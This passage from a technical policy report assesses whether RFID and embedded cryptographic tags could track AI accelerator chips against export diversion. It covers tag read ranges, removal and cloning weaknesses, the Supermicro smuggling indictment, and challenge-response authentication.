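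In a related project, Gong, Gao and colleagues tested coils for powering dielets and found that only about 1/500 of the power arrived across half a millimetre, a loss of 27 dB (*RF and Acoustic methods for Power & Communication*). At that loss, the probe would have to send about 25 milliwatts to deliver SHIELD's 50 microwatts, which is easy. Moving the probe 0.6 millimetres to one side cut the received power to a quarter.

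Gong and colleagues also designed a range extender, a set of additional coils that relays power to the dielet. They report a loss of 42 dB at 10 centimetres with the extender, but it is unclear whether they measured or calculated this. At that loss, the probe would have to send about 0.8 watts, not counting losses in the dielet's power circuits. A range of 10 centimetres therefore seems achievable, but the additional coils would presumably have to be on or near the package, which loses some of the advantage of a tag the size of a dust speck.

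Northrop Grumman planned a final trial for January 2019, in which testers would slip counterfeit parts into a real supply chain to see whether the system detected them. No results seem to be public. In January 2019, Leef said in Route Fifty's *Can DARPA secure the electronics supply chain?* (2019) that DARPA was testing two prototype dielets and still aiming for a price of one cent.

AFCEA later reported that SHIELD had reached technology readiness level 6, which usually means a prototype has worked in realistic conditions, and that DARPA was looking for partners to put it into use. DARPA's programme page now lists SHIELD as complete and names no company that adopted it. The agency's next programme in this area, Automatic Implementation of Secure Silicon, aimed to have design software add security features to a chip's own circuits.

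SHIELD shows that engineers can fit a passive tag with strong encryption inside a chip package, but it does not establish that chipmakers would want to buy one, even at a cent each.

### North Carolina State's tag for the host die

The closest public proposal to a passive tag for AI accelerators came from North Carolina State University in 2021. Its researchers built a tag circuit measuring 125 by 245 micrometres that follows the EPC Gen2 standard, so it works with ordinary warehouse readers. NC State's *Smaller Chips Open Door to New RFID Applications* suggests building it into computer chips, and RFID Journal's *Researchers Develop What May Be the Smallest RFID Chip* (2021) lists graphics processors among the targets. The purpose was again to catch counterfeits, and the article discusses processors in appliances, cars and other devices rather than in data centres.

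In an ordinary tag microchip, the circuits that boost the voltage typically take up at least a quarter of the area. The North Carolina State design leaves them out and runs its logic directly on the alternating current from the antenna. All but six of its building blocks came from the factory's standard library, which should make the design fairly easy to move to another manufacturing process. On a large, 800-square-millimetre accelerator die, the circuit would take up about 0.004 percent of the area.

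The drawback is that the tag needs much more power. Its sensitivity is −2 dBm, or about 0.63 milliwatts, which is roughly 160 times what a current −24 dBm tag microchip needs. With an antenna gain of 1 and the US limit of 4 watts EIRP, the free-space formula gives

r = (0.328 / 12.57) · √(4 / 0.00063) ≈ 2.1 metres.

The researchers expected a read range of about 3 metres, which would require an antenna gain of about 2. That is a reasonable gain for a full-sized label, but they had not yet tested the tag close to other materials. The tiny dimensions are also those of the circuit alone, without the antenna it still needed. Paul Franzon, who led the work, pointed out that a tag's size depends mainly on its antenna, not its microchip.

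An antenna small enough for a die or package would have a much lower gain. If the gain were −20 dBi, for example, the antenna would collect a hundredth as much power as one with a gain of 1, and the range would fall by a factor of ten, to about 0.2 metres. The range on a real accelerator could be much shorter.

The formula is also less reliable at such short distances, because it assumes that the reader's antenna is small compared with the distance to the tag. Engineers usually require a distance of at least 2D²/λ, where D is the width of the antenna, which is about 38 centimetres for a panel 25 centimetres wide. At 20 centimetres the formula is only a rough guide, and within about 5 centimetres, at the edge of the near field, it stops being useful. For the North Carolina State tag, the formula predicts a read range of about 5 centimetres at an antenna gain of about −32 dBi. Finding the range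 with any weaker antenna would require a detailed simulation or a measurement.

A packaging plant could extend the range by using a more sensitive microchip. By the formula, a −24 dBm microchip with the same −20 dBi antenna would have a range of 2.6 metres in open air. An in-package tag could therefore have a considerably longer range than the on-die design, if the package had room for the antenna and kept metal away from it.

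### MIT's "tag of everything"

A shorter wavelength lets a good antenna fit on a tiny chip. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a tag that works at 260 GHz, where the wavelength is just over a millimetre. The tag has four antennas and an encryption processor on a chip of 1.2 by 1.3 millimetres, with no external parts (Khan, Ibrahim and colleagues, *CMOS THz-ID*, 2020). The team proposes embedding it in larger computer chips and puts its cost at a few cents (I-Connect007, *Cryptographic "Tag of Everything" Could Protect the Supply Chain*, 2020).

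The surface of a tagged object also reflects the reader's wave, and this reflection can mask the tag's reply. The MIT tag therefore shifts the frequency of its reply by 2 MHz and rotates its direction of vibration by 90 degrees, so the reader can separate the two. It can also steer its reply towards a reader up to 30 degrees to one side.

The MIT team measured two-way communication at 5 centimetres, about 100 times the distance planned for SHIELD, but the test conditions were favourable. The tag runs on light that passes through tiny holes in its antennas to light-sensitive diodes below. When the researchers powered it this way, it started up and sent a signal to the reader, but the light disturbed its receiver and it could not complete the security check. The full check worked only when they supplied power from outside.

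No light would reach a tag inside an opaque package. Khan and colleagues write that the tag would have to draw power from the 260 GHz wave instead. MIT slides from 2024 list a later chip that turns such waves into current.

That approach shortens the range, because range in the free-space formula is proportional to wavelength. With the same EIRP, antenna gain and sensitivity, a tag at 260 GHz has about 1/284 of the range of one at 915 MHz. The MIT tag uses up to 21 microwatts. With an EIRP of 4 watts, a tag antenna gain of 1 and no conversion losses, the reader could supply that power out to only about 4 centimetres.

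Khan and colleagues compare the MIT tag with other very small ones. A 116-micrometre "dielet" radio by Zhao and colleagues had a range of about 1 millimetre. An earlier chip, which received at 24 GHz and transmitted at 60 GHz, had a range of 50 centimetres but was about three times the size of the MIT tag. Neither supported cryptographic authentication.

| Tag | Size | Reading distance | Basis for the distance |
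|---|---|---|---|
| SHIELD dielet | 100 × 100 µm | 0.5 mm | Plan described by Scientific American |
| Zhao and colleagues' dielet | 116 × 116 µm | About 1 mm | Figure cited by Khan and colleagues |
| MIT "tag of everything" | 1.2 × 1.3 mm | 5 cm | Measured by Khan and colleagues |
| 24/60 GHz chip | 3.7 × 1.2 mm | 50 cm | Figure cited by Khan and colleagues |
| North Carolina State tag | 125 × 245 µm, plus a separate antenna | About 3 m | The researchers' expectation |

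### Obstacles inside an AI accelerator

Without published measurements on accelerator packages, this assessment relies mainly on physics. An accelerator is a much worse place for a radio tag than a small military component. Many accelerators draw 700 watts or more, and delivering that much power and removing the heat takes a lot of metal.

Most of the metal around the chip is on top of it. Some packages have a metal lid that spreads the heat, and in others the cooler presses directly on the silicon. The cooler is a finned heat sink or, in liquid-cooled servers, a cold plate, which is a metal block with coolant running through it. A 915 MHz radio wave loses about 63 percent of its remaining strength in every 2.2 micrometres of copper. A plate 1 millimetre thick is about 450 times that depth, so effectively nothing gets through. Lower frequencies go deeper, but at 13.56 MHz, the frequency contactless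 cards use, the same loss still takes only 18 micrometres.

The underside of the package is not much better for an antenna. The package sits on a dense grid of solder joints, with layers of copper wiring above and below them to carry hundreds of amperes. In most large accelerators, the die is also mounted with its circuits facing down, so the antenna of an on-die tag would lie between the silicon and this wiring, with the cooler on the other side. The MIT tag's antennas radiate from the front of the chip, so they would point into the copper wiring.

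The remaining option is to put a tag on the rim of the package, outside the lid, and keep the wiring away from it. The rim of a large accelerator package is several centimetres long, which leaves room for a much better antenna than would fit on a dielet. Some commercial server tags are only about 4 centimetres long and can be read from more than a metre away when mounted on metal. A tag on the rim would have to be thinner and would sit right beside a large cooler, so it would probably have a shorter range, but it looks like the best chance of reading an embedded tag from more than a few centimetres away.

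Ultrasound could avoid some of these problems. Gong and colleagues note that radio waves do not suit metal packages, and they built a tiny ultrasound sensor to receive power and data through the package instead. They tested it behind plastic covers of various thicknesses, but not behind metal. In later work, they hoped to extend its range from millimetres to more than a metre.

The server adds another layer of metal. A reader in the aisle might detect a well-placed tag through the server's vents, but a probe with a range of half a millimetre could not. The inspector would have to shut the server down, slide it out, open it and perhaps remove the cooler from each accelerator, which would take far longer than SRI's one to two seconds for a check. If dismantling and reassembly took 15 minutes per chip, which is only a guess, checking the roughly 80,000 chips in the Supermicro case would take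 20,000 hours, or about ten years of one person's working time.

Inspecting loose chips would be much quicker. An accelerator on a factory tray has no cooler or server around it, so a machine could scan each chip as it passed. A customs officer who had already opened a crate of accelerator cards could scan them by hand, if the tag was on an exposed part of the package.

A cheap experiment could settle some of these questions. A laboratory could fix small commercial tags to the rim of a scrapped accelerator, refit the cooler, and measure how much reader power each tag needed, first on a bench and then inside a closed server. This would provide the first measurements of the antenna losses, though it would not show how well a custom tag would work.

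### Comparison with the keys already in accelerators

An embedded tag with a secret key would partly duplicate the secret key that many accelerators already contain. The Department of Defense's *Secure Edge* (2025) notes that Nvidia has built confidential computing and secure boot into its hardware and software. Secure boot stops a chip from starting with unapproved software. Confidential computing protects data even from the people who run the server, and it normally relies on a secret key inside each chip, which the chip can use to sign messages that prove its identity.

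US congressman Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that much of the technology to track chips after sale was already built into Nvidia's products. Independent technical experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed.

For a running accelerator, the chip's own key is clearly better than a tag. A remote server can request a signed reply over the internet, without anyone opening a case. The key is also part of the chip that does the computing, whereas an in-package tag is only next to it. This method requires power, a network connection and an operator who allows the chip to reply.

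An inspector could use a tag to check an accelerator that is switched off, such as one in a crate, on a repair bench or in a pile of scrap, without installing it in a server. But the inspector would already have the chip at hand and could usually read the serial number on its package, so the tag would do little to help locate missing chips. It would mainly provide stronger evidence that the chip was genuine and that nobody had altered its package, which is what DARPA wanted from SHIELD.

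The two can also be combined. The patent *On-chip RF interrogation for heterogeneous RFIDS* covers a chip with its own miniature reader, which communicates with a dielet fixed to the chip's surface and has a port for outside equipment. Because the reader is always within range, a data centre could check every dielet without opening a server. But the built-in reader presumably needs the host chip to be running, and a running accelerator can already identify itself with its own key.

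## Removing a tag or moving it to another object

An RFID reader detects the tag, not the chip, so any conclusion about the chip depends on how hard it is to move one without the other. This property is called binding. A poorly bound tag can still work normally after it is separated from the chip, and its readings can then be wrong about where the chip is.

Smugglers have reason to put a lot of work into removing a tag. At roughly $31,000 per chip, a server with eight accelerators holds about $250,000 worth of chips, and an hour of labor costs almost nothing by comparison. Smugglers may therefore be able to remove tags held on by glue that would stop a shoplifter.

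### How binding fails

Smugglers may also destroy the tag. In a Houston case, prosecutors allege that a US warehouse stripped Nvidia's markings from goods bound for China and relabeled them as a nonexistent brand, SANDKYAN, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Any RFID label on those goods would presumably have been thrown away with the other markings.

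A working tag can also stay behind when somebody takes the chip. A tag on a shipping carton stays with the carton when somebody repacks the server, and a tag on a server's case stays with the case when somebody pulls out the accelerators. Reads of the case's tag still look correct, but anyone who opens the case will see empty slots.

Moving a genuine tag to another object is worse for an auditor than removing it, because the auditor can then find the expected number in the expected place, on an object that looks like the right machine.

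| What happened | What the reader detects | What an auditor sees on looking |
|---|---|---|
| Tag destroyed | Nothing | A chip without a working tag, or no chip |
| Tag left behind | The expected number | An empty box, case or slot |
| Tag moved to a stand-in | The expected number | An object that seems to be the right one |

A tag moved to another object still replies when scanned, so the auditor has no missing reply to investigate. Scanning it more often only adds more records that look correct.

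### The Supermicro indictment

US prosecutors allege a fraud of this kind, though with printed labels, in an indictment unsealed on 19 March 2026 over servers that Supermicro built with Nvidia chips. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes a company in Southeast Asia that bought about $2.5 billion worth of the servers in 2024 and 2025, posing as their final user. A logistics firm allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

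Prosecutors allege that the defendants convinced Supermicro's own compliance staff that the machines were still in Southeast Asia by setting out thousands of "dummy" servers, which were non-working replicas. EconoTimes reports that the compliance team counted 2,107 servers during an audit in August 2025. That many real servers would hold about 17,000 chips if each had eight accelerators.

In December 2025 the Commerce Department planned its own check. Before the inspectors came, two brokers allegedly moved labels and serial number stickers onto some of the same replicas and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing it.

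Prosecutors also describe plenty of deception that better labels would not have prevented. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment, mentions a "friendly" auditor and false lease agreements that suggested the buyer had enough data-centre space for everything it had ordered. One of the brokers allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

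The original defendants were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, according to the court docket cited in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026). He admitted four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls, but his plea does not establish every detail in the indictment. According to EconoTimes, Sun is due to be sentenced on 8 September 2027, and Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty, is due in court on 3 May 2027. Chang has not appeared in court.

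Supermicro is not a defendant. On the day of the arrests, it said the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it was cooperating with investigators (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*). In August, it added that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

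Prosecutors widened the case on 8 December 2026 by adding a defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, and alleging that some of the diversion was on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). Shao is a fugitive, according to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). The two biggest alleged smuggling cases may therefore overlap, so adding their chip totals together could count some chips twice.

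### From printed labels to RFID labels

The Supermicro case shows what prosecutors think smugglers will do to pass an inspection, but it is not evidence of how hard an RFID label is to move. Both kinds of label have the same basic weakness, which is that they are held on by glue and moving one to another object moves its number too.

RFID would have made the August count much faster. A worker could have scanned 2,107 servers in under 11 minutes at the pace RFID Solutions Online reported for ODIN's tests, 40 servers in 12 seconds. But if someone had already moved the tags to replicas, the scan would have found every tag and wrongly counted the replicas as servers.

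An RFID audit might be easier to fool in one respect than a check of printed serial numbers. Someone checking printed numbers has to look at each machine up close, and might notice something odd about a replica. RFID's usual advantage is that a worker can scan a pallet without opening the boxes, but the worker then doesn't see the machines.

An RFID reader at the warehouse door wouldn't necessarily have helped either. It would have logged the tags arriving with the real servers, but if the tags stayed in the warehouse when the servers left, it would have logged no departures, which would have fit the false story. A camera at the door would have been more useful, and prosecutors have published camera images of the alleged label-moving.

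RFID offers some defences that ink does not. A manufacturer can design a tag to stop working when someone peels it off, or give it a secret key that makes it hard to copy. The key does not stop someone from moving the tag to another object, because a genuine tag on a replica still has its key and will pass any test of that key.

Inspectors could expose a non-working replica by trying to run it. A server that cannot start has no working accelerators. If a server does start, it can use the secret keys in its chips to identify them. Testing every machine in a warehouse would be slow, but inspectors could test a few at random.

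### Hidden trackers

US authorities have also hidden active trackers in some shipments of AI servers. Investigators can follow these without having a reader nearby or relying on a warehouse manager's honesty.

At least some smugglers seem to expect trackers and look for them. Resellers in China told Reuters in 2025 that they regularly searched diverted servers for trackers. Reuters also cited a court document from a 2025 smuggling case in which one alleged conspirator told another to look carefully for a tracker on the servers. The message does not show how often such searches succeed.

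Smugglers who find a tracker can remove it from the servers, just as they can remove a label. They can then destroy it or leave it somewhere harmless, where it keeps reporting that location after the servers have moved.

Passive tags are at a disadvantage when a tracker has to stay secret. If the law required one on every accelerator, everyone would know about it. Officials could hide an extra passive tag in a few servers, but an ordinary EPC Gen2 tag replies to any compatible reader in range, including a smuggler's. A privacy setting that shortens the read range, like the one in Impinj's M800 series, would make a hidden tag harder for smugglers to find, but officials would also have to get closer to read it unless they could switch the setting off.

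A hidden tag could still help an inspector in a warehouse like the one in the Supermicro case, because a replica with the right sticker but no hidden tag would look suspicious. This would work only until smugglers learned to look for the hidden tag, and it would never show where the real server had gone.

### Tamper-evident tags

A tamper-evident tag changes detectably when somebody removes it. The simplest kind has a label so fragile that peeling it tears the antenna, and the tag stops replying. Another kind has a thin loop of wire that breaks, but the microchip and main antenna survive, so the tag can still transmit its number along with a warning that the loop is broken.

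Tags whose antenna tears or whose tamper loop breaks on removal need someone to act on the evidence. A tag with a torn antenna doesn't reply, so the auditor needs a list of the tags that should reply and has to look for any that don't. If the loop is broken, the reader has to request the warning and the software has to pass it on. The owner's staff can leave out inconvenient results if they do the scanning, so an outsider has to inspect at least some of the tags.

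Tamper evidence also comes too late to stop a diversion. In the Supermicro case, about seven months passed between the alleged shipments of spring 2025 and the Commerce Department's check that December. A broken tag found then would have been good evidence of a problem, but the servers would already have been in China for months.

Repairs will also break some tags, because technicians have to open servers to replace faulty parts, and somebody will have to supply replacement tags. A dishonest employee with a supply of these could use them instead of moving the old tags. To guard against this, the supplier could give every replacement a new number and record who used it, but it would have to do so in every data centre that holds controlled chips.

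Fragile tags are unreliable even at detecting removal, according to *A Packageless Anti-Tampering Tag Utilizing Unclonable Sub-THz Wave Scattering* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2024), because someone can detach them gently and the damage can be repairable. One of the researchers, Ruonan Han of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had a fragile tag on his windscreen. His car wash used it to stop members from passing their tags to other drivers, according to MIT News' *This tiny, tamper-proof ID tag can authenticate almost anything*.

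### MIT's glue-pattern tag

Lee and colleagues built a tag that checks its own glue. It is a development of MIT's earlier 260 GHz "tag of everything", which had a secret key but no defence against being moved. The new tag works like this:

1. The manufacturer mixes metal particles about 0.3 millimetres across into the glue and sticks the tag, a bare chip of 4.2 square millimetres, to the item.
2. A reader sends a 263 GHz wave to the tag. The tag directs part of the wave through a narrow slot, down through its own silicon and into the glue.
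3. The particles scatter the wave in a pattern that depends on where each of them lies. Other slots collect some of the scattered wave, and the tag sends it back to the reader.
4. The tag repeats this for 16 combinations of slots and directions, which together make up a fingerprint of the glue.
5. Software compares the fingerprint with one that the manufacturer recorded when it first attached the tag.

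The signal's wavelength is about a millimetre, short enough for the particles to affect the wave noticeably. An ordinary RFID signal has far too long a wavelength for this. Peeling off the tag disturbs the particles, so a moved tag should still give the correct number, but its fingerprint should no longer match.

The comparison proved difficult, so the team trained a neural network to do it, using 820 pairs of readings. The network classified 152 of 153 test pairs correctly (99.34 percent), but with so few test pairs, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3.6 percent. Even one error in 153 would mean about 520 wrong results if an auditor scanned 80,000 chips, roughly the number in the Supermicro case. Some of these could be false alarms, and others could be moved tags that passed. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that practical use would need more data.

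The test was also less demanding than a real attack. The researchers pressed the chip against interchangeable glue samples and supplied its clock signal from outside, rather than peeling tags off and sticking them back on. This showed that the system can distinguish between glue patterns, but not how well it would detect an expert trying to preserve the pattern. Han's claim that nobody can duplicate the response applies if the counterfeiter destroys the glue layer.

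The paper also doesn't report any tests of heat or ageing. The glue would have to keep its pattern while the accelerator warmed up and cooled down many times over several years of use. If the pattern drifted, the auditor would have to accept looser matches, which would help smugglers, or more false alarms.

The reading distance is about 4 centimetres, and the reader has to be within 10 degrees of the correct angle. The tag also runs on light, which is scarce inside a closed server. An inspector would therefore have to unpack a server to scan a tag on its case, and open the server to scan one on an accelerator.

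A tag on each server's case would still improve a warehouse inspection. Moving the tag to a replica, as the brokers allegedly moved the stickers, would probably spoil the fingerprint. But the glue binds the tag only to the surface underneath, so the owner can still remove the accelerators and leave the case behind with its fingerprint intact.

### Tags that cannot be peeled off

Embedding the tag in the accelerator's package would leave no label to peel off and would be a strong defence against the fraud that prosecutors describe. A replica server would have no embedded tags, and neither would a real server whose accelerators had been removed. If a technician moved an accelerator to another board or server, its tag would go with it. The owner would need either the real accelerators or copied tags to pass a full scan.

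An embedded tag can still stop replying, and an accelerator will work normally even if the tag in its package is dead. Tamper sensors like SHIELD's would not help, because a destroyed dielet cannot transmit what they recorded. An auditor also cannot assume that every unresponsive tag was tampered with, since some will have failed on their own and metal may be blocking others.

The more tags fail on their own, the more chips an auditor has to look for. Suppose 1 percent of embedded tags fail this way. Among 80,000 accelerators, 800 tags would not respond, and an owner who had diverted 300 chips could blame those missing responses on faulty tags too. The auditor would have to look for all 1,100 chips. At 15 minutes each, the same rough guess as for opening a server and removing a cooler, this would take 275 hours, or about seven weeks of one person's work. That is feasible for a case of this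 size, and much quicker than examining all 80,000 by hand.

A designer could instead make the accelerator start only if its tag replied, so that destroying the tag would also disable the chip. Chipmakers would probably resist this, because a fault in a part worth a few cents could disable a $31,000 accelerator.

A simpler remedy is to count every tag that doesn't respond as a missing chip until the owner produces the chip. The owner is then responsible for faulty tags and gains nothing at an audit by destroying one. This rule would work best on a cloud company that wants to keep buying accelerators for years, because a front company that plans to disappear after one large order has much less to lose.

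## Cloned tags and tag authentication

A cloned tag is a second tag or device that a reader accepts as the original. An owner who must produce the chip whenever a tag doesn't respond may prefer to supply a clone. Tamper-evident glue doesn't prevent cloning, because the copyist can leave the original tag in place.

A copy of a tag works if the tag only identifies itself, which it does by sending a number. If the tag also authenticates itself, by proving that it holds a secret without revealing it, copying the number is not enough. Anyone with the right equipment can duplicate a car's number plate, which only identifies the car, but they can't start a modern car just by knowing the serial number of its key, because the key authenticates itself.

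A unique serial number is as easy to copy as any other number. It is unique only because an honest manufacturer never issues it twice, and somebody else can still put it on another tag. A longer number doesn't help, since a tag has to send the whole number to every reader that queries it.

### What a basic Gen2 tag proves

A basic EPC Gen2 tag provides no authentication. In *Shoehorning Security into the EPC Standard*, Bailey and Juels (2006) wrote that the early standard had essentially none of the cryptography that more powerful devices use for authentication, because its designers had simple "license plate" tags in mind.

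Each tag has a tag identifier (TID), separate from its product number, that can give limited protection against copying. The microchip's manufacturer writes the TID. If the manufacturer gives each microchip a different TID and locks it permanently, nobody can turn an ordinary tag into an exact copy of another by rewriting its memory. But any reader can normally obtain the TID, and a device built to imitate tags can send it.

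A tag may also have an access password, which a reader must send before the tag lets it change protected data. GS1's *EPC® Radio-Frequency Identity Generation-2 UHF RFID Standard* (2026), the current version, warns that this exchange is "not cryptographically secure" and that neither side should treat the other as authenticated afterwards. A separate kill password lets a reader permanently disable the tag. This would be a liability on an AI accelerator, because anyone who learned the password could do so by radio.

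The standard has a bit that marks a tag as non-removable. The bit is useful if the manufacturer sets it honestly, but it is only stored data, so a cloned tag can send the same bit.

### The 2009 passport-card study

In 2008, the United States began issuing the Passport Card, an identity document for entry by land and sea that contains an EPC Gen2 tag. Washington State put similar tags in its enhanced driver's licences. In 2009, Koscher, Juels and colleagues, in *EPC RFID Tag Security Weaknesses and Defenses*, reported tests on one Passport Card and two of the licences.

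The researchers copied both kinds of document onto ordinary commercial tags, which returned the same product number and TID as the originals. The TIDs on these documents gave only the microchip's manufacturer and model, not a unique serial number, as the standard then allowed. The Department of Homeland Security had called the TID a "powerful tool" against cloning, but it told the researchers that it had learned about unique TIDs too late to include them.

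The copies were incomplete because the researchers could not read the access passwords or the Passport Card's kill password. A border system that tested these passwords could have detected the copies, but the researchers thought the real system probably did not test them. They also tried using the passwords as makeshift authentication, which was feasible but technically delicate.

A copied tag would not necessarily have got an impostor across the border, because the card's number brings up the holder's photo for the border officer to check. There is no equivalent photo for an accelerator, but an inspector could check the tag against the serial number on the package or the secret key inside the chip. Koscher and colleagues also warned that officers might rely too heavily on the tag. Similarly, an auditor who sees every expected number on screen might inspect the machines less closely.

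An AI chip's owner may want to copy its tag and can study it at close range for months, so any secret in the tag has to be safe from the person who holds it. For a traveller's card, the likely copyist is a stranger, and the study found that strangers could read a card from at least 50 metres away down a long hallway.

Version 2 of the standard, published in October 2013, after the study, lets readers and tags authenticate each other cryptographically, according to RFID Journal's *GS1 Ratifies EPC Gen2v2, Adds Security Features, More Memory*. The current text also requires tags to support a TID with a serial number. This makes simple copying harder, but as Koscher and colleagues pointed out, a reader cannot distinguish a real tag from a programmable device that sends the same TID.

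According to GS1, an EPC Gen2 tag may support several cryptographic methods or none, and Degnan notes that versions 2 and 3 of the standard both leave the choice of cipher to the user. A rule that required only "an EPC Gen2 tag" on every accelerator would therefore allow tags that anyone could copy. The rule would have to require authentication, and the chip registry would have to record which tags support it, so that inspectors never accept an ID number without authentication from a tag that supports it.

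### When a registry would detect a copy

Suppose a registry lists an accelerator in a data centre in Penang, and the accelerator's tag sends only a number. The owner ships the accelerator to Shanghai with the tag still attached and puts a copy of the tag on a replica in Penang. The registry's record then depends on which of the two tags a cooperating reader scans.

| Tags scanned | What the registry contains |
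|---|---|
| Original and copy | The same number in both Shanghai and Penang |
| Copy only | One chip, in Penang as declared |
| Original only | One chip, in Shanghai |
| Neither | No recent record |

The registry receives conflicting records only if readers scan both the original tag and its clone. If the original is in a building with no cooperating reader, the registry's records show one chip with a consistent history.

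Even when both tags are scanned, detecting the copy depends on the time between scans. Penang and Shanghai are about 3,600 kilometres apart, roughly four hours by cargo jet, so scans one hour apart cannot come from the same chip. Scans a month apart could come from a chip that somebody moved, so the registry would need to compare them with the transfers the owner had declared. Conflicting scans don't show which tag is the copy, so somebody would have to inspect the tags in person.

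The chance of a conflict depends on whether the diverted chips are dispersed or kept together. Suppose auditors scan every tag in Penang each year, and each diverted accelerator has a 2 percent chance per year of passing a cooperating reader. If the owner diverted 300 accelerators and each passed a reader independently of the others, the probability of at least one conflict in a year would be 1 − 0.98³⁰⁰, or 99.8 percent. But smuggled chips often travel together and may end up in the same building. If either all 300 pass a cooperating reader or none do, the probability is only 2 percent.

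Cloned tags can also hide extra chips within one site. If a data centre had 100 registered accelerators and 10 smuggled ones with copies of their tag numbers, a scan would show 100 different numbers, matching the registry, because stock software normally lists each number once. An inspector who counted the accelerators would find 110.

Heikamp, Pan and colleagues found related gaps in more elaborate systems, which record a product's route through a series of readers. Their January 2026 security review, *A Systematic Security Analysis for Path-based Traceability Systems in RFID-Enabled Supply Chains*, covers 17 published designs. In every one, a product could make an unexpected detour while the system still reported the expected route. None could guarantee that the recorded route was complete if an attacker interfered. Several also had other flaws, such as accepting stops in the wrong order.

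These results probably make the designs look more secure than they are, because the review leaves out physical attacks on tags and, like most of the designs, assumes that a tag never leaves its product. Smugglers could physically attack tags or remove them from their products.

### Challenge and response

Authentication makes copying harder because the correct reply changes every time. A server called the verifier sends a new random challenge through the reader, and the tag encrypts it with its secret key and returns the result, as DARPA's SHIELD dielets do. The verifier encrypts the same challenge with its own copy of the key. If the two results match, it concludes that the reply came from a device with the right key.

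In the Penang example, the copied tag would send the correct number but fail authentication, because whoever made it never obtained the key. The registry would detect the copy in Penang even if no reader ever scanned the original in Shanghai.

The challenge has to be fresh because a recorded answer will be correct again if its challenge is reused. It also has to be long enough that random challenges rarely repeat. If someone has recorded k answers and the verifier picks m-bit challenges at random, the chance that the next challenge is one of those recorded is at most k/2ᵐ. With a million recorded answers, that is about 1 in 4,300 for a 32-bit challenge and 1 in 18 trillion for a 64-bit one.

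Challenge and response also reduces the need to trust whoever operates the reader. With a basic tag, a dishonest owner may not need a cloned tag, since staff could type the expected number into a report. But they cannot make up the answer to a challenge that the server has just sent. Whoever runs the server still has to trust the operator on other points, such as where the reader is and what the tag is attached to.

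The strength of the exchange depends on the cipher. Koscher and colleagues cite researchers who broke an earlier Texas Instruments cryptographic tag, which used 40-bit keys, or about 1.1 trillion possibilities. AES-128, a widely used standard cipher, has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, which is too many to try.

Tag designers sometimes invent simpler ciphers to save power. Wu (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of a Lightweight RFID Authentication Protocol*, breaks a recently proposed one and describes a long history of similar failures. Wu adds that formal checks of the order and content of messages cannot make a scheme secure if its cipher is weak. A regulator should therefore insist on a cipher that outside experts have studied for years, even if a new one might allow a longer range.

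### The cost in power, range and money

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish several "crypto suites" for EPC Gen2 tags, each specifying how a tag and a reader should use a standard cipher. BSI's *Crypto suite AES-128 security services for air interface communications* describes the suite for the AES-128 cipher, which lets a reader authenticate a tag, a tag authenticate a reader, or both. ISO/IEC (2026) published a new edition of this suite in March.

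Encryption takes power, which reduces the range modestly. Impinj lists a sensitivity of −24 dBm for ordinary reads of its M775 microchip and −22.5 dBm for authentication, so authentication takes about 1.41 times the power. In the earlier free-space example, this would shorten the range by about 16 percent, from 26 metres to 22. Impinj advertises authentication at up to 10 metres.

NXP's *UCODE DNA Track* page shows a similar gap for a microchip that uses AES, which needs −19 dBm for reads and −18 dBm for authentication. This gives ranges of about 15 and 13 metres. Both are less than half the 34 metres the formula gives for NXP's newer UCODE X, but much of the difference probably comes from the age of the UCODE DNA Track, which NXP no longer makes.

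Metal and a small antenna would shorten the range of a tag on or inside an accelerator far more than encryption would. In the near field, the power a tag can collect falls with the sixth power of distance, so needing 1.41 times the power for encryption would shorten its range by only about 6 percent.

Encryption also takes time, and the reader has to keep the tag powered throughout. In some countries, readers must change frequency at regular intervals, which can interrupt a long calculation. The EPC Gen2 standard allows a tag to save its progress and resume when the reader detects it again. Interruptions should rarely be a problem for an inspector, who can hold a reader still, but they could matter at a warehouse door with a pallet moving through.

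The keys also take up memory. EM Microelectronic sells a microchip that can store either two keys and 1,792 bits of user data or six keys and 1,280 bits. It can have a tamper loop, so a single tag could be authenticated and show whether somebody had peeled it off.

Degnan says strong cryptography is rare on RFID tags because it requires silicon area, money, time, power and software, and asks whether most users need it. A shop has little reason to protect a disposable label on a shirt. Saetia and colleagues' general rule is that identifying an object should not cost more than the identification is worth. By that rule, an accelerator easily justifies a better tag, since even a $10 one would add only about 0.03 percent to its price.

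### Who holds the keys

Managing the keys would be harder than paying for the tags. With AES and similar ciphers, the verifier needs the same secret key as the tag. Anyone who obtained the verifier's key database could therefore imitate every tag in it without going near an accelerator.

Impinj's *How to Combat Counterfeits with Secure, Scalable RAIN RFID Product Authentication* (2025) describes a commercial version of such a system. Impinj uses a specially secured machine to generate a different key for each M775 microchip, writes the key into the microchip, and checks the tag's responses through its own online service. The reader never needs the key, so a stolen reader doesn't reveal it. But an inspector needs a connection to the service, and everyone who relies on the result has to trust Impinj.

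For AI chips, someone would have to decide whether the tag maker, the chipmaker or a government should run this service. The chipmaker may not want to find out that its customers are diverting chips, and a foreign government may object to a US agency logging every inspection on its territory.

Sharing keys more widely makes both inspection and forgery easier. In SupAuth, one of the systems that Heikamp and colleagues reviewed, all the readers share a secret key, so anyone who controls one reader can forge a valid route. This would be a serious flaw for tracking accelerators, because their owners might operate many of the readers.

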